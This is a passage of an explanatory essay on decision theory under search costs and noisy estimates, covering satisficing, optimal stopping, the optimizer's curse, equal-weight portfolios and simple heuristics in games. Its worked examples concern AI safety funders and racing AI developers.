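Searching takes time and money, so even someone who is certain that a better option exists has to decide how long to look for it. Nearly every search ends with better options still unfound. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes how people with limited knowledge and computing power cope with this. They *satisfice*, meaning they take an option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one.

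### Aspiration levels

Economists of the time assumed that people can rank every possible outcome and calculate which option is best. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can do this in situations of any complexity. He proposed instead that a person sets an *aspiration level*, the lowest result that counts as satisfactory, and examines options one at a time until one reaches it. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much.

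This can save a lot of work. Sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can go about 10²⁴ different ways. When Simon looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two games.

Aspiration levels also help when a chooser cares about several things that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness may not know how much salary a better climate is worth. She can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all.

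The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, describe a study of online used-car dealers, almost all of whom started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars at the same dealership could therefore have different prices if one had been there longer. Dealers waited less time before cutting prices in places with more people and more competitors, where they could tell sooner from an unsold car that the price was too high.

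### The stopping rule

Mathematicians have worked out how high the aspiration level should be when the chooser knows what she is likely to find. According to *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026), the first problem of this kind was Arthur Cayley's, about when to stop drawing tickets from a lottery urn. In a simple modern version, each look costs c and reveals one new option, whose value X is random and independent of the others. A chooser who already has an option worth z should keep it when

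c ≥ E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the expected improvement from one more look. Finding something worse than z counts as zero, because she can ignore it.

Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The next option beats z with probability (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it is better by (100 − z)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (100 − z)²/200. Setting this equal to c gives a cut-off of

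z = 100 − √(200c).

The cut-off is 80 if each look subtracts 2 from the chooser's result, and 90 if it subtracts 0.5. A chooser who loses 2 per look and finds an option worth 80 should stop, even though a fifth of all options are better. The table shows her average result with other cut-offs.

| Lowest value she accepts | Average value of what she takes | Average number of looks | Net value at cost 2 | Net value at cost 0.5 |
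|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 48 | 49.5 |
| 50 | 75 | 2 | 71 | 74 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 | 87.5 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 75 | 90 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 20 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 100 | −100.5 | 49.5 |

At a cost of 2, someone who holds out for an option in the top 1% gets a nearly perfect one, but she would have done far better by taking the first one she saw.

She needs to consider only one more look. Whatever she finds, she will then hold something at least as good as z, so the expected improvement from the following look can't be larger than from this one. If one look isn't worth taking, a longer search isn't either. The textbook chapter *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models* adds that the cut-off is the same if she can't go back to options she has passed over, as long as she can search indefinitely. She would never want to go back, because any option too poor to stop for earlier is still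 too poor.

### Where to look first

People can often see differences between options before investigating them. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of an organization that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and takes longer. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing.

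Alpha is a much better project than omega if the organization can develop only one. But if it can develop both, it should start with omega. If omega works, the organization doesn't need to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. Weitzman calculates that, after allowing for interest, the expected value is 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha.

His general rule gives each option a *reservation price*, the value of z at which investigating that option would exactly repay its cost. The chooser investigates the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops when she has found something worth more than the reservation price of every option left. Ignoring interest, an option that costs c to investigate and yields R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/p. Omega's reservation price is 240 − 20/0.2 = 140,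 and alpha's is 70.

An unlikely alternative can therefore be worth investigating first, even though adopting it untested would be a mistake. This assumes that investigating it is harmless. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for the possibility that investigating an option causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and wipes out the rewards. If developing omega had a 20% chance of causing such an accident, its reservation price would fall to about 51, and the organization should start with alpha. Some research on dangerous AI capabilities may carry this kind of risk.

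### What it is worth to find out

The *value of perfect information* is how much better a chooser would expect to do if she could learn all the relevant facts before choosing:

VPI = E[value of the best option in the true state] − expected value of the option that looks best now.

In the Miners case, knowing all the relevant facts would save 100 miners instead of 90, so that knowledge is worth ten lives. No investigation can be worth more, because none can reveal more than all the relevant facts.

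Proving that a better option exists can make information more valuable without changing which option is best now. Suppose a foundation's usual grant is worth 10, and it is considering two untried projects. It thinks there is a 10% chance that one is worth 30 and the other −30, and a 90% chance that both are worth −30. An investigation costing 5 would reveal what each project is worth. With that information, the foundation would expect 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 before paying for the investigation. This is only 2 more than its usual grant, so it should not investigate.

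Then a critic proves that one of the two projects is worth 30, but can't say which. Perfect information is now worth 30 − 10 = 20, so the foundation should pay for the investigation. But if it had to make a grant today, it should make the usual one, because picking A or B at random has an expected value of zero.

Real investigations are less reliable. If this one named the right project 80% of the time, following it would be worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18, so the foundation should pay up to 8 for it. If it were right 60% of the time, following it would be worth only 6. The foundation would do better to ignore the result, so it should pay nothing. In this case, the investigation has to be right more than two thirds of the time to be of any use.

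Proving that a better option exists does not always justify searching for it either. The chooser who holds an option worth 80 already knows that better ones exist, but the improvement she could expect from another look would only be worth as much as the effort of looking. Critics who want people to keep searching need to give some idea of how hard the better option is to find.

### A funder with a deadline

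Suppose an AI safety funder wants to pay one group to run a new research programme. It has time to review five more proposals before it must commit the money. Each proposal is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 units, and each review costs 2 units. The funder has just read a proposal worth 75.

If applicants are willing to wait, the funder should read another proposal. The expected improvement is 25²/200, or about 3.1, which is more than the review costs. The cut-off stays at 80 until the reviews run out, and then the funder takes the best proposal it has seen. *Optimal Stopping* (Russo, 2023) proves a similar result for someone selling an asset by a deadline, who forgoes interest on the money by waiting.

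But if applicants take other work as soon as the funder passes them over, it should accept the proposal worth 75. To see why, start from the deadline. With one review left, the funder would have to take whatever came next, which is worth 50 − 2 = 48 on average, so it should accept anything better than 48 now. With more reviews left, each cut-off comes from the one after it:

cut-off with k reviews left = 48 + (cut-off with k − 1 reviews left)² / 200.

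| Reviews left | Cut-off if applicants wait | Cut-off if they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 72.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 65.7 |
| 2 | 80 | 59.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 48 |

In both cases, a critic could truthfully say that a quarter of all proposals are better than the one worth 75, but that is a reason to keep looking only if the applicants will wait.

The funder should also count the delay that each review causes. If powerful AI may arrive soon, research that starts later may be worth less, and each review might reduce the funder's gain by 8 units instead of 2. The cut-off would then be 60, even if applicants are willing to wait, and the funder should take the proposal worth 75 at once.

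A funder also needs to know roughly what proposals are worth, and one entering a new field may not. If it assumed that values are spread evenly up to 100, but its first ten proposals were all worth less than 40, it should doubt that assumption and probably lower its aspiration level. Under an even spread, ten such proposals in a row would happen only about once in ten thousand times.

### Is satisficing just optimizing with costs counted?

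The ideal searcher in these examples has an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. Even someone who will accept only the best option may need an aspiration level. In the "secretary problem", an employer sees candidates in random order, can't call anyone back, and wants to hire the best one. Artinger and colleagues report that the solution is to interview the first 37% without hiring anyone and then hire the first person who is better than all of those.

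Satisficing can therefore be seen as optimizing with the costs of searching included. Simon partly agreed, but his main point was that people generally don't know what it costs to discover new options, so they can't weigh those costs against the gains. In an appendix, he worked out the best price for a house seller to accept each day, which equals what she can expect to get if the house doesn't sell that day and she sets the best possible prices afterwards. But to calculate it, she needs nearly complete information about the offers she might receive on every later day. He thought real sellers would start with a high price, watch the offers come in and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations".

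If choosing takes effort, so does deciding how much effort to spend on choosing, and so does deciding how much to spend on that decision. Artinger and colleagues credit the economist John Conlisk with pointing out that this regress is infinite. Someone who tried to optimize at every level would never reach the original choice.

In familiar problems, this may not matter much. When each look costs 2, a searcher who guesses a cut-off of 75 gets a net value of 79.5, and one who guesses 85 gets about 79.2. Working out the exact cut-off would gain either of them less than 1 unit, which is less than half the cost of a look. Deciding whether to work it out matters even less, so they can go with the guess. But we can see this only because we know how the values are distributed. A searcher in an unfamiliar field might guess 99 and lose a great deal, and she has no way to calculate how much effort to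 put into avoiding that mistake.

She has to end the regress with a rule she hasn't shown to be optimal. She may still have evidence for it if people have used it successfully on similar problems. For example, Artinger and colleagues describe a comparison of ways to divide money among investments, in which none of the sophisticated models, given ten years of data, consistently beat an equal split. Simple rules tend to lose this advantage as more data become available. In another comparison, across 63 datasets, it vanished with larger samples.

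Satisficing and optimizing lead to the same behaviour when the chooser knows the odds and the costs, but a satisficer can still use her rule when she doesn't know them. An optimizer can approve of this by treating expected value as the criterion of rightness and satisficing as the decision procedure. She would then abandon a particular aspiration level if the evidence showed that another worked better.

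### Taking less when more is free

People who satisfice in experiments still tend to take the best option they have seen. In one experiment that Artinger and colleagues describe, participants switched to better options as they found them and stopped looking when one passed their aspiration level, so any better options they missed were ones they had not seen.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a more controversial view, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain in *Tough enough?* with another house sale. The owner has a very good offer but could get a higher price, which she would prefer, with no extra effort. Slote thinks she may rationally accept the lower offer because it is already good enough. He similarly claimed that an act can be morally right even if the agent knows of a better one that is no harder to do.

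Philip Pettit objected in 1984 that the seller can't justify her choice. She ranks the higher offer above the lower one, and any reason she gives for accepting the lower offer, such as that it would pay for her retirement, supports the higher offer at least as well. If she has another reason, such as liking the buyer who made the lower offer, then the higher offer isn't better all things considered, so she isn't choosing a worse option.

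Ben Bradley later argued that satisficing theories of morality would also let people prevent good things from happening for no reason. Suppose that an outcome worth 80 is good enough and a project is about to produce 100. According to the theory, someone who sabotaged the project so that it produced only 80 would do nothing wrong, even if nobody benefited. A defender could reply that people may do less than the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice. This is more plausible, but it no longer covers the seller who could have had more without sacrificing anything.

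Slote's example also seems harmless because the money is the owner's to give up. A funder that knowingly picks a grant worth 80 over an equally easy one worth 90 gives up benefits that would have gone to other people. "Ours is good enough" is therefore a poor answer to a critic who offers a specific, better alternative that takes no extra time or money to adopt. But the funder can reasonably give that answer when the critic asks it to keep searching, because searching takes time and money.

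### When every option is beaten by another

Pettit's objection is strongest when there is a best option. The philosopher Cliff Landesman described a charitable trust that has none. Its money grows faster than the cost of doing good, so it can always help more people by waiting another year. Suppose it could save 1,000 lives today and that this number grows by 5% a year. Spending the money next year would save 1,050 lives, and spending it in 30 years would save about 4,300, but if the trustees always wait, they will never save anyone.

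The trustees always know of a better option that they could easily adopt, which is to spend the money later. But if they switch whenever a better option is available, they never spend the money, which is the worst result. They have to choose a date they know is suboptimal and stick to it. A critic can still correctly say that spending in 30 years saves more lives than spending now, but can't reject a date just because a later one is better, since that is true of every date.

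This case requires growth that never ends and a trust that is sure to survive. If there is a 6% chance each year that the trust will lose its money, waiting a year multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 1.05 × 0.94, or 0.987, so the trustees should spend everything now. The same may be true of money for reducing AI risk, because it could become useless after a catastrophe or a lock-in. A yearly chance of that above about 4.8% would outweigh growth of 5%.

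### Robust satisficing

The stopping rule requires probabilities, and under deep uncertainty the evidence doesn't settle them. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) recommends *robust satisficing* for such cases. The chooser decides what result would be satisfactory, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of possible futures.

Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a student choosing a college. She could score each college on everything she cares about, weight the scores and pick the highest total. But her scores might be wrong, her interests might change, and she can't predict whether she will like her roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. They suggest she ask how wrong her estimates could be before each college became unsatisfactory, and choose the one with the most room for error. They think this would be good advice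 even for someone with unlimited computing power, because she would still lack information about the world.

Planners apply a similar idea in robust decision-making, which tests policies against many simulated futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used it in 2000 to study whether governments should subsidize energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon. Robalino and Lempert modeled a varied population deciding how to use energy, and compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Some inputs had a single estimate, but others had a range, which left too many combinations to simulate. They used a search algorithm to select a representative 1,611, and then varied the five inputs that mattered most.

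They measured each policy's *regret*, which is how far it fell short of the best policy in a given scenario. They found that combining the tax and the subsidy could work better than a tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technologies improved with scale or people learned about them by using them. The last step is to search the full range of possibilities for counterexamples.

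A robustly satisfactory plan need not be the best one in any scenario, as in this hypothetical choice between three AI safety plans.

| Plan | Value if powerful AI comes early | Value if it comes in the middle | Value if it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Slow | 10 | 65 | 100 |
| Mixed | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If 50 is satisfactory, only the Mixed plan meets that standard in every scenario. As in the Miners case, some other plan would do better in each scenario. If the scenarios were equally likely, Sprint would have the highest expected value, about 63, so someone who trusted those probabilities would choose it. The result also depends on the standard. If the planners raised it from 50 to 65, Mixed would fall short in every scenario, while Sprint and Slow would each meet it in two.

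Mogensen and Thorstad sympathize with the motive behind robust satisficing. A policy that is optimal under someone's best guess about the probabilities could be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. But since nobody has seen the method's long-term results, they think the case for using it to make long-term decisions has to rest mainly on intuitions about how to choose.

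They also worry that it relies on hidden probabilities. To say that one plan is satisfactory in "more" futures than another, we need a way to measure sets of futures, and this measure may work like a probability. In the table, Sprint and Slow tie when the standard is 65. Dividing the late scenario into "late" and "very late", with the same values in each, has the same effect as giving it more weight. Slow then meets the standard in three scenarios out of four, and Sprint in only two.

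The worry may be answerable if we count probability estimates instead of futures. Many philosophers think that weak evidence does not support any single estimate as the correct one. If so, measuring a set of estimates does not mean assigning each one a probability of being correct. But Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to see how to avoid the problem when counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

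They also ask why a robust plan should be satisfactory in many cases rather than optimal in many cases, and they answer by comparing probability estimates to voters. Suppose 40% of voters prefer a carbon tax and 60% prefer a combination of tax and subsidy. If there are two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax wins with 40% to 30% for each version. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, supporters of the combination can vote for both versions, and the tax loses. Counting the estimates on which a policy is satisfactory works like approval voting, so planners can't change the winner just by dividing one policy into several similar ones.

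This defence requires a fixed standard, whereas robust decision-making usually measures regret. Suppose the planners in the table consider a plan satisfactory if its regret is at most 40. Mixed passes in all three scenarios. Someone then proposes a reckless plan worth 150 if AI comes early and nothing otherwise. Mixed now has a regret of 90 in the early scenario, so it fails there and is tied with Slow, although neither plan has changed in value. With a fixed standard of 50, the new proposal would not affect whether either plan is satisfactory.

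Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is also more appropriate for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made Earth uninhabitable would be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it, in which case its regret would be zero. They don't go as far as endorsing robust satisficing, because imitating another voting method might work as well as imitating approval voting, or better, without using a standard for what is good enough.

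## When the better option only looks better

The ideal searcher in the last section learns exactly what an option is worth when she examines it. Funders and their critics only get estimates, and the option with the highest estimate usually turns out to be worth less than estimated.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Their simplest illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect a gain of 0.85 on average and get nothing. The bias comes from choosing the highest estimate, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive.

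The overestimate averages 1.54 with ten worthless options and 2.51 with a hundred, and it doubles if the errors double in size. A critic who compares a strategy with a hundred roughly estimated alternatives will therefore nearly always find one that looks better, even if none is better.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. After a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation, they published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

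| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance that the highest estimate belongs to the best option | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

When the gap is 1, the chooser picks the best option almost three times out of four but overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper reported 0.22.) A disappointing result is therefore weak evidence that the choice was wrong. A critic can also be right that a rival option is better but greatly overestimate how much better.

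### Correcting an estimate

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. Suppose that the true values of options of a certain kind are normally distributed around a *prior mean*, with variance τ². Suppose also that errors in the estimates are normally distributed around zero, with variance σ². Then

corrected value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

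where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. It ranges from 1, when estimates are perfect and the correction changes nothing, to 0, when they are pure noise and every corrected estimate equals the prior mean.

Suppose a funder's current strategy is known to be worth 10. A critic estimates that a rival is worth 20, but rivals of this kind are worth only 5 on average. The rival's corrected value is 5 + 15w, where w is the share of the variance in such estimates that comes from true differences in value rather than error. The corrected value is more than 10 only if w is more than one third, which means the error variance has to be less than twice the variance of the true values.

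| Typical error, compared with the typical spread of true values | w | Corrected value of the rival | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.8 | 17 | Switch |
| Equally large | 0.5 | 12.5 | Switch |
| Twice as large | 0.2 | 8 | Stay |
| Three times as large | 0.1 | 6.5 | Stay |

In the second row, the critic is right to recommend switching, but the funder should expect to gain 2.5, not 10. If switching itself loses 3, the funder should keep its current strategy.

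The prior mean matters as much as w. If rivals of this kind were worth 8 on average, w would only have to exceed one sixth to justify switching. If they were worth nothing on average, w would have to exceed one half. Two people can therefore agree on the estimate and its reliability but disagree about switching because one thinks most new ideas are worthless.

The correction often leaves the ranking unchanged. If every option has the same prior mean and the same w, the option with the highest estimate also has the highest corrected value. The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. With a prior mean of 5, a speculative project with an estimate of 20 and a w of 0.2 has a corrected value of 8, while a well-studied project with an estimate of 16 and a w of 0.8 has a corrected value of 13.8.

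The formula does not include the number of options. If the prior is right and the errors are independent, the winner's corrected value is right on average, however many rivals it beat. But the formula assumes that each estimate is unbiased before anyone compares it with the others. A critic who estimates one rival in ten ways and reports the highest figure breaks that assumption, so the correction will be too small.

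People can sometimes estimate the prior from the options themselves. Suppose a funder's estimates for fifty grants have a variance of 100, and it knows from past results that its errors have a variance of 60. The true values then have a variance of about 40, so w is about 0.4. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used a method of this kind, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did an article that the blogger co-wrote, published the next year. The James–Stein estimator similarly pulls every measurement towards zero by an amount that depends on the measurements.

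### Equal division against optimized portfolios

This problem has been measured in investing. An investor with N assets to choose from can put 1/N of her money in each. Some other division will almost certainly give a better return for the risk, and the economist Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to find the best one from the assets' average returns, their volatility and the correlations between them. But the investor has to estimate all of these from past data.

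*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal division with 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's and several designed to cope with errors in the estimates. According to an earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), the researchers fitted each model to 120 months of returns, recorded its portfolio's return in the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

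| Assets | Best division in hindsight | Equal division | Markowitz's model, using past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| National stock indexes | 0.209 | 0.128 | −0.072 |
| US portfolios sorted by company size and value, plus four market factors | 0.536 | 0.175 | −0.003 |

The first two columns show that better portfolios existed, some with more than twice the Sharpe ratio of equal division. The last column shows what happened to an investor who tried to find them. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal division on the Sharpe ratio or on the two other measures, including how much trading each strategy required.

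Markowitz's model did badly because it turns small errors in the estimates into large errors in the portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues give the example of two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the model's solution is to put 635% of her money into it and bet 535% against the other. With equal volatility, the weights are proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. These add up to only 0.17, so scaling them to total 100% makes both very large. Some of the models that did better left out the estimated average returns and used only the volatilities and correlations, which are easier to estimate.

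DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data an investor needs before Markowitz's model can be expected to win. If she has to estimate only the average returns, the number of months is

M = N / (S*² − S₁²),

where S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S₁ is that of equal division. With 25 assets, an S* of 0.15 and an S₁ of 0.12, which are realistic figures for US shares, this comes to 25 / 0.0081, or about 3,100 months. Fifty assets would take twice as long. Having to estimate the volatilities and correlations as well makes the wait longer still.

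The wait for fifty assets became well known as "five hundred years", but Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind it is messier than the story. The figure depends heavily, for example, on how much better the best portfolio is. If the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and equal division has a ratio of 0.2, the formula gives a wait of 208 months, or about 17 years, for 25 assets. In one simulated market with fifty assets, the wait was 158,043 months, or about 13,000 years, but the two ratios were 0.1477 and 0.1466, so an investor would lose almost nothing by never finding the best portfolio.

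Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied by blaming the forecasts rather than the optimizing. Studies that favoured equal division had predicted future returns from returns over a short recent period, which can imply, for example, that cash will beat shares because it did over the past five years. Kritzman and colleagues built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets using simpler forecasts. For some they assumed that all assets have the same expected return, and for others they estimated returns from much longer histories. The optimized portfolios usually beat equal division. They restated the argument in a 2025 note, calling optimization "a far better starting point than just giving up".

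The objection applies to DeMiguel and colleagues, whose ten-year periods are also short for estimating average returns. But they too had tested a portfolio that ignores average returns, and it did not consistently beat equal division, so poor forecasts can't explain the whole disagreement.

Newer data partly support both sides. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with returns up to 2023 and again found no model that won on every dataset and measure. But models had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the original study. They attribute the increase to more volatile markets. They then let the models use all the data available at each date instead of only the last 120 months. On US industry portfolios, the Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's model rose from 0.06 to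 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal division. On US market sectors, it fell from 0.14 to 0.12 and stayed below equal division.

Another approach is to optimize less. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, limit the number of assets before optimizing, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate. Their smaller portfolios did better than portfolios built by applying the same methods to every available asset.

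An investor in 2009 who learned that better portfolios existed would probably have done worse by switching to Markowitz's model with ten years of data. She might have done better with a version based on longer histories or fewer assets, but to find out which, she would have had to test the versions on returns she had not used to fit them.

### Simple rules in games

The value of a strategy often depends on what other people do. Game theory's standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own. *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* (Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, 2020) tests whether playing the equilibrium does better than following simple rules when players know little about each other.

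They simulated games in which two players meet only once and choose at the same time. Each player had between 2 and 20 possible actions, and up to 80% of the payoffs were hidden, so players had to guess them. The players' interests tended to agree in some sets of games, tended to conflict in others, and showed no tendency either way in the rest. Each of ten strategies (equilibrium play, random choice and eight heuristics) played every strategy, including itself, in 25,000 games of each type.

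One of the heuristics, *Level-1*, picks the action with the highest average payoff for the player, as if the opponent chose at random. Suppose Up gives the player 58, 32 or 94, depending on what the opponent does, and Down gives 70, 41 or 23. Level-1 picks Up, because its average is 61 and Down's is 45. In the full game these numbers come from, Down is the equilibrium choice. It gives 12 more than Up if the opponent also plays the equilibrium, but 71 less if the opponent makes the third choice. *Dominance-1* works like Level-1 but first rules out any of the opponent's actions that would be worse for the opponent than some other action, whatever the player does.

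| Strategy | Average score, neutral games | Average score, shared interests | Average score, conflicting interests | Average score, all games | Score against its worst opponent, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-1 | 26.1 | 40.8 | 16.4 | 27.7 | 8.2 |
| Level-1 | 25.7 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 27.4 | 7.9 |
| Maximize the two players' total payoff | 20.4 | 44.8 | 3.4 | 22.8 | 2.7 |
| Nash equilibrium | 18.7 | 43.1 | 1.9 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
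| Maximize one's own worst payoff | 16.5 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| Random choice | 0.9 | 7.3 | −4.3 | 1.3 | −5.4 |

Dominance-1 and Level-1 had the best overall averages. Two heuristics that require more calculation, and assume that the opponent is using Level-1 or something more sophisticated, came next with 24.7 and 23.6. On a third measure, which considered every possible mixture of opponents, Dominance-1 and Level-1 again came first and second. But simple rules did not always do well. Choosing the action with the largest possible payoff averaged only 17.3, and Level-1 scored −23.5 against its worst opponent when interests conflicted.

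Missing information hurt equilibrium play most, for much the same reason that estimation errors hurt Markowitz's model. One wrongly guessed payoff can move the equilibrium to a different action, but it barely changes an average over many payoffs. When interests conflicted and 20% of payoffs were hidden, equilibrium play matched its full-information choice less than a fifth of the time.

The contest was somewhat unfair to equilibrium play. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig considered only equilibria in which each player picks a definite action, and had the equilibrium player choose at random when a game had none. When players' interests conflicted, 21% of games with two actions and 93% of games with twenty had no such equilibrium. When they counted only games that had one, equilibrium play was among the strategies with the best averages, though some simpler rule always did about as well. They also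 chose the opponents, which included a random player. Because players met only once, they could not learn about each other, build a reputation or punish bad behaviour, as governments and AI companies can.

The games are also a weaker test of abandoning a strategy than the portfolios. An equilibrium choice is best only if the other player also makes the equilibrium choice, so players who used Level-1 had no guarantee that equilibrium play would be better, even with full information.

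### Estimates without feedback

Investors see a new return every month. An AI safety funder can see whether a research group published its results, but not whether the results made an existential catastrophe less likely. The funder therefore can't measure its errors by comparing its estimates with outcomes, and has to find w some other way.

One way to estimate w is to have two reviewers score the same proposals separately. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores equals w. But AI safety reviewers often read the same papers and share assumptions about how AI will develop. If the true values, the reviewers' shared error and each reviewer's own error all have a variance of 1, the scores have a correlation of 2/3, although the true w is only 1/3. For the rival with an estimate of 20 and a prior mean of 5, the funder would then calculate a corrected value of 15. The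 correct figure is 10, the same as the current strategy's value. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the individual errors but not the shared one.

Errors also grow when people multiply guesses, as they must to estimate the value of adding an expiry date to a space treaty. If each of three guesses is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 6.7. If the true values of grants typically differ by a factor of 3, applying the correction to the logarithms of the values gives a w of 1/4. A grant that looks sixteen times as good as a typical one is then probably about twice as good.

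These calculations assume normal distributions. The formula may shrink a very high estimate too much if a few interventions really are hundreds of times better than the rest, or too little if a few estimates are wildly wrong. Without records of how past interventions turned out, nobody can say which problem is worse in AI safety.

A funder could copy the more successful portfolio models and ignore the inputs it estimates worst. It might score proposals on the team's record and whether the experiment could answer its question, while treating every project in a field as equally valuable for the long-term future. This works well if the projects differ little in long-term value. But if some speed up dangerous technology, ignoring the difference could do more harm than estimating it badly.

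The success of equal division is not much of an argument for Maxipok either. Equal division requires no estimates, while followers of Maxipok have to estimate how much each project reduces existential risk, so the optimizer's curse applies to the projects they choose. Equal division also protects investors who dislike risk from large losses on any one asset, but a funder that only wants to maximize expected value has no such reason to spread its money.

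### Errors in the estimate of the current strategy

In the example with the rival estimated at 20, the current strategy was known to be worth 10. In AI safety, the current strategy's value is usually an estimate too. If an organization's founders chose its strategy because it had the highest estimated value of several, that estimate is probably too high.

Suppose strategies like the current one are also worth 5 on average. If the current strategy's estimate of 10 has weight w₁ and the rival's estimate of 20 has weight w₂, their corrected values are 5 + 5w₁ and 5 + 15w₂. The rival is better if w₂ is more than a third of w₁.

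| How reliable is the estimate of the current strategy? | w₁ | w₂ | Current strategy, corrected | Rival, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 |
| Well tested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9 | 8 |
| Partly tested | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 8 |
| No better than the rival's | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 | 8 |

If the two estimates are equally reliable, the rival strategy is ahead no matter how noisy they are, though its lead may be too small to justify switching. A defender who discounts only the critic's estimate would wrongly keep the current strategy in the cases in the last two rows.

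Experience with a strategy makes estimates of its value more reliable, but only for results that people can observe. After ten years of making grants to reduce existential risk, a funder may know which researchers finish their projects and which kinds of grant tend to fail, but hardly more than its critics about how much the grants reduced the risk. It should therefore give its current strategy some extra credit for competent execution, which a new programme might take years to match, but not treat its estimate of the long-term benefits as certain.

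Some errors change the value of both strategies by the same proportion. If the values of 10 and 20 both depend on an estimate of how many people will live in the future, and the real number is half that estimate, the values become 5 and 10, and the rival is still twice as good. A funder can therefore sometimes be more confident about which strategy is better than about what either one is worth.

A funder can reduce the bias from having picked a winner by asking new reviewers to score both strategies without seeing the earlier figures. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options whose true value is zero, the winner's first score averages 0.85, but a second, independent score averages zero. The second score is much less useful if the new reviewers rely on the same mistaken assumptions as the first reviewers.

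## Better outcomes that no single developer can bring about

A funder that identifies a better strategy can adopt it, but a developer of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) may know what would be better and still be unable to bring it about, because the outcome also depends on its rivals. The usual example is a coordinated slowdown, which no developer can achieve alone because it controls only its own actions.

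### Two games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, and a developer that pauses alone gets 1. The right choice depends on what a developer would get by racing alone, which might be 5 or 3.

| What the other developer does | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing, if racing alone pays 5 | Payoff from racing, if racing alone pays 3 |
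|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Races | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If racing alone yields 5, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Racing is better by 1 whatever the other developer does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paused. Neither has made a mistake that more evidence or thought would correct. The pair of choices is suboptimal, but showing one developer that both would do better by pausing does not give it a reason to pause.

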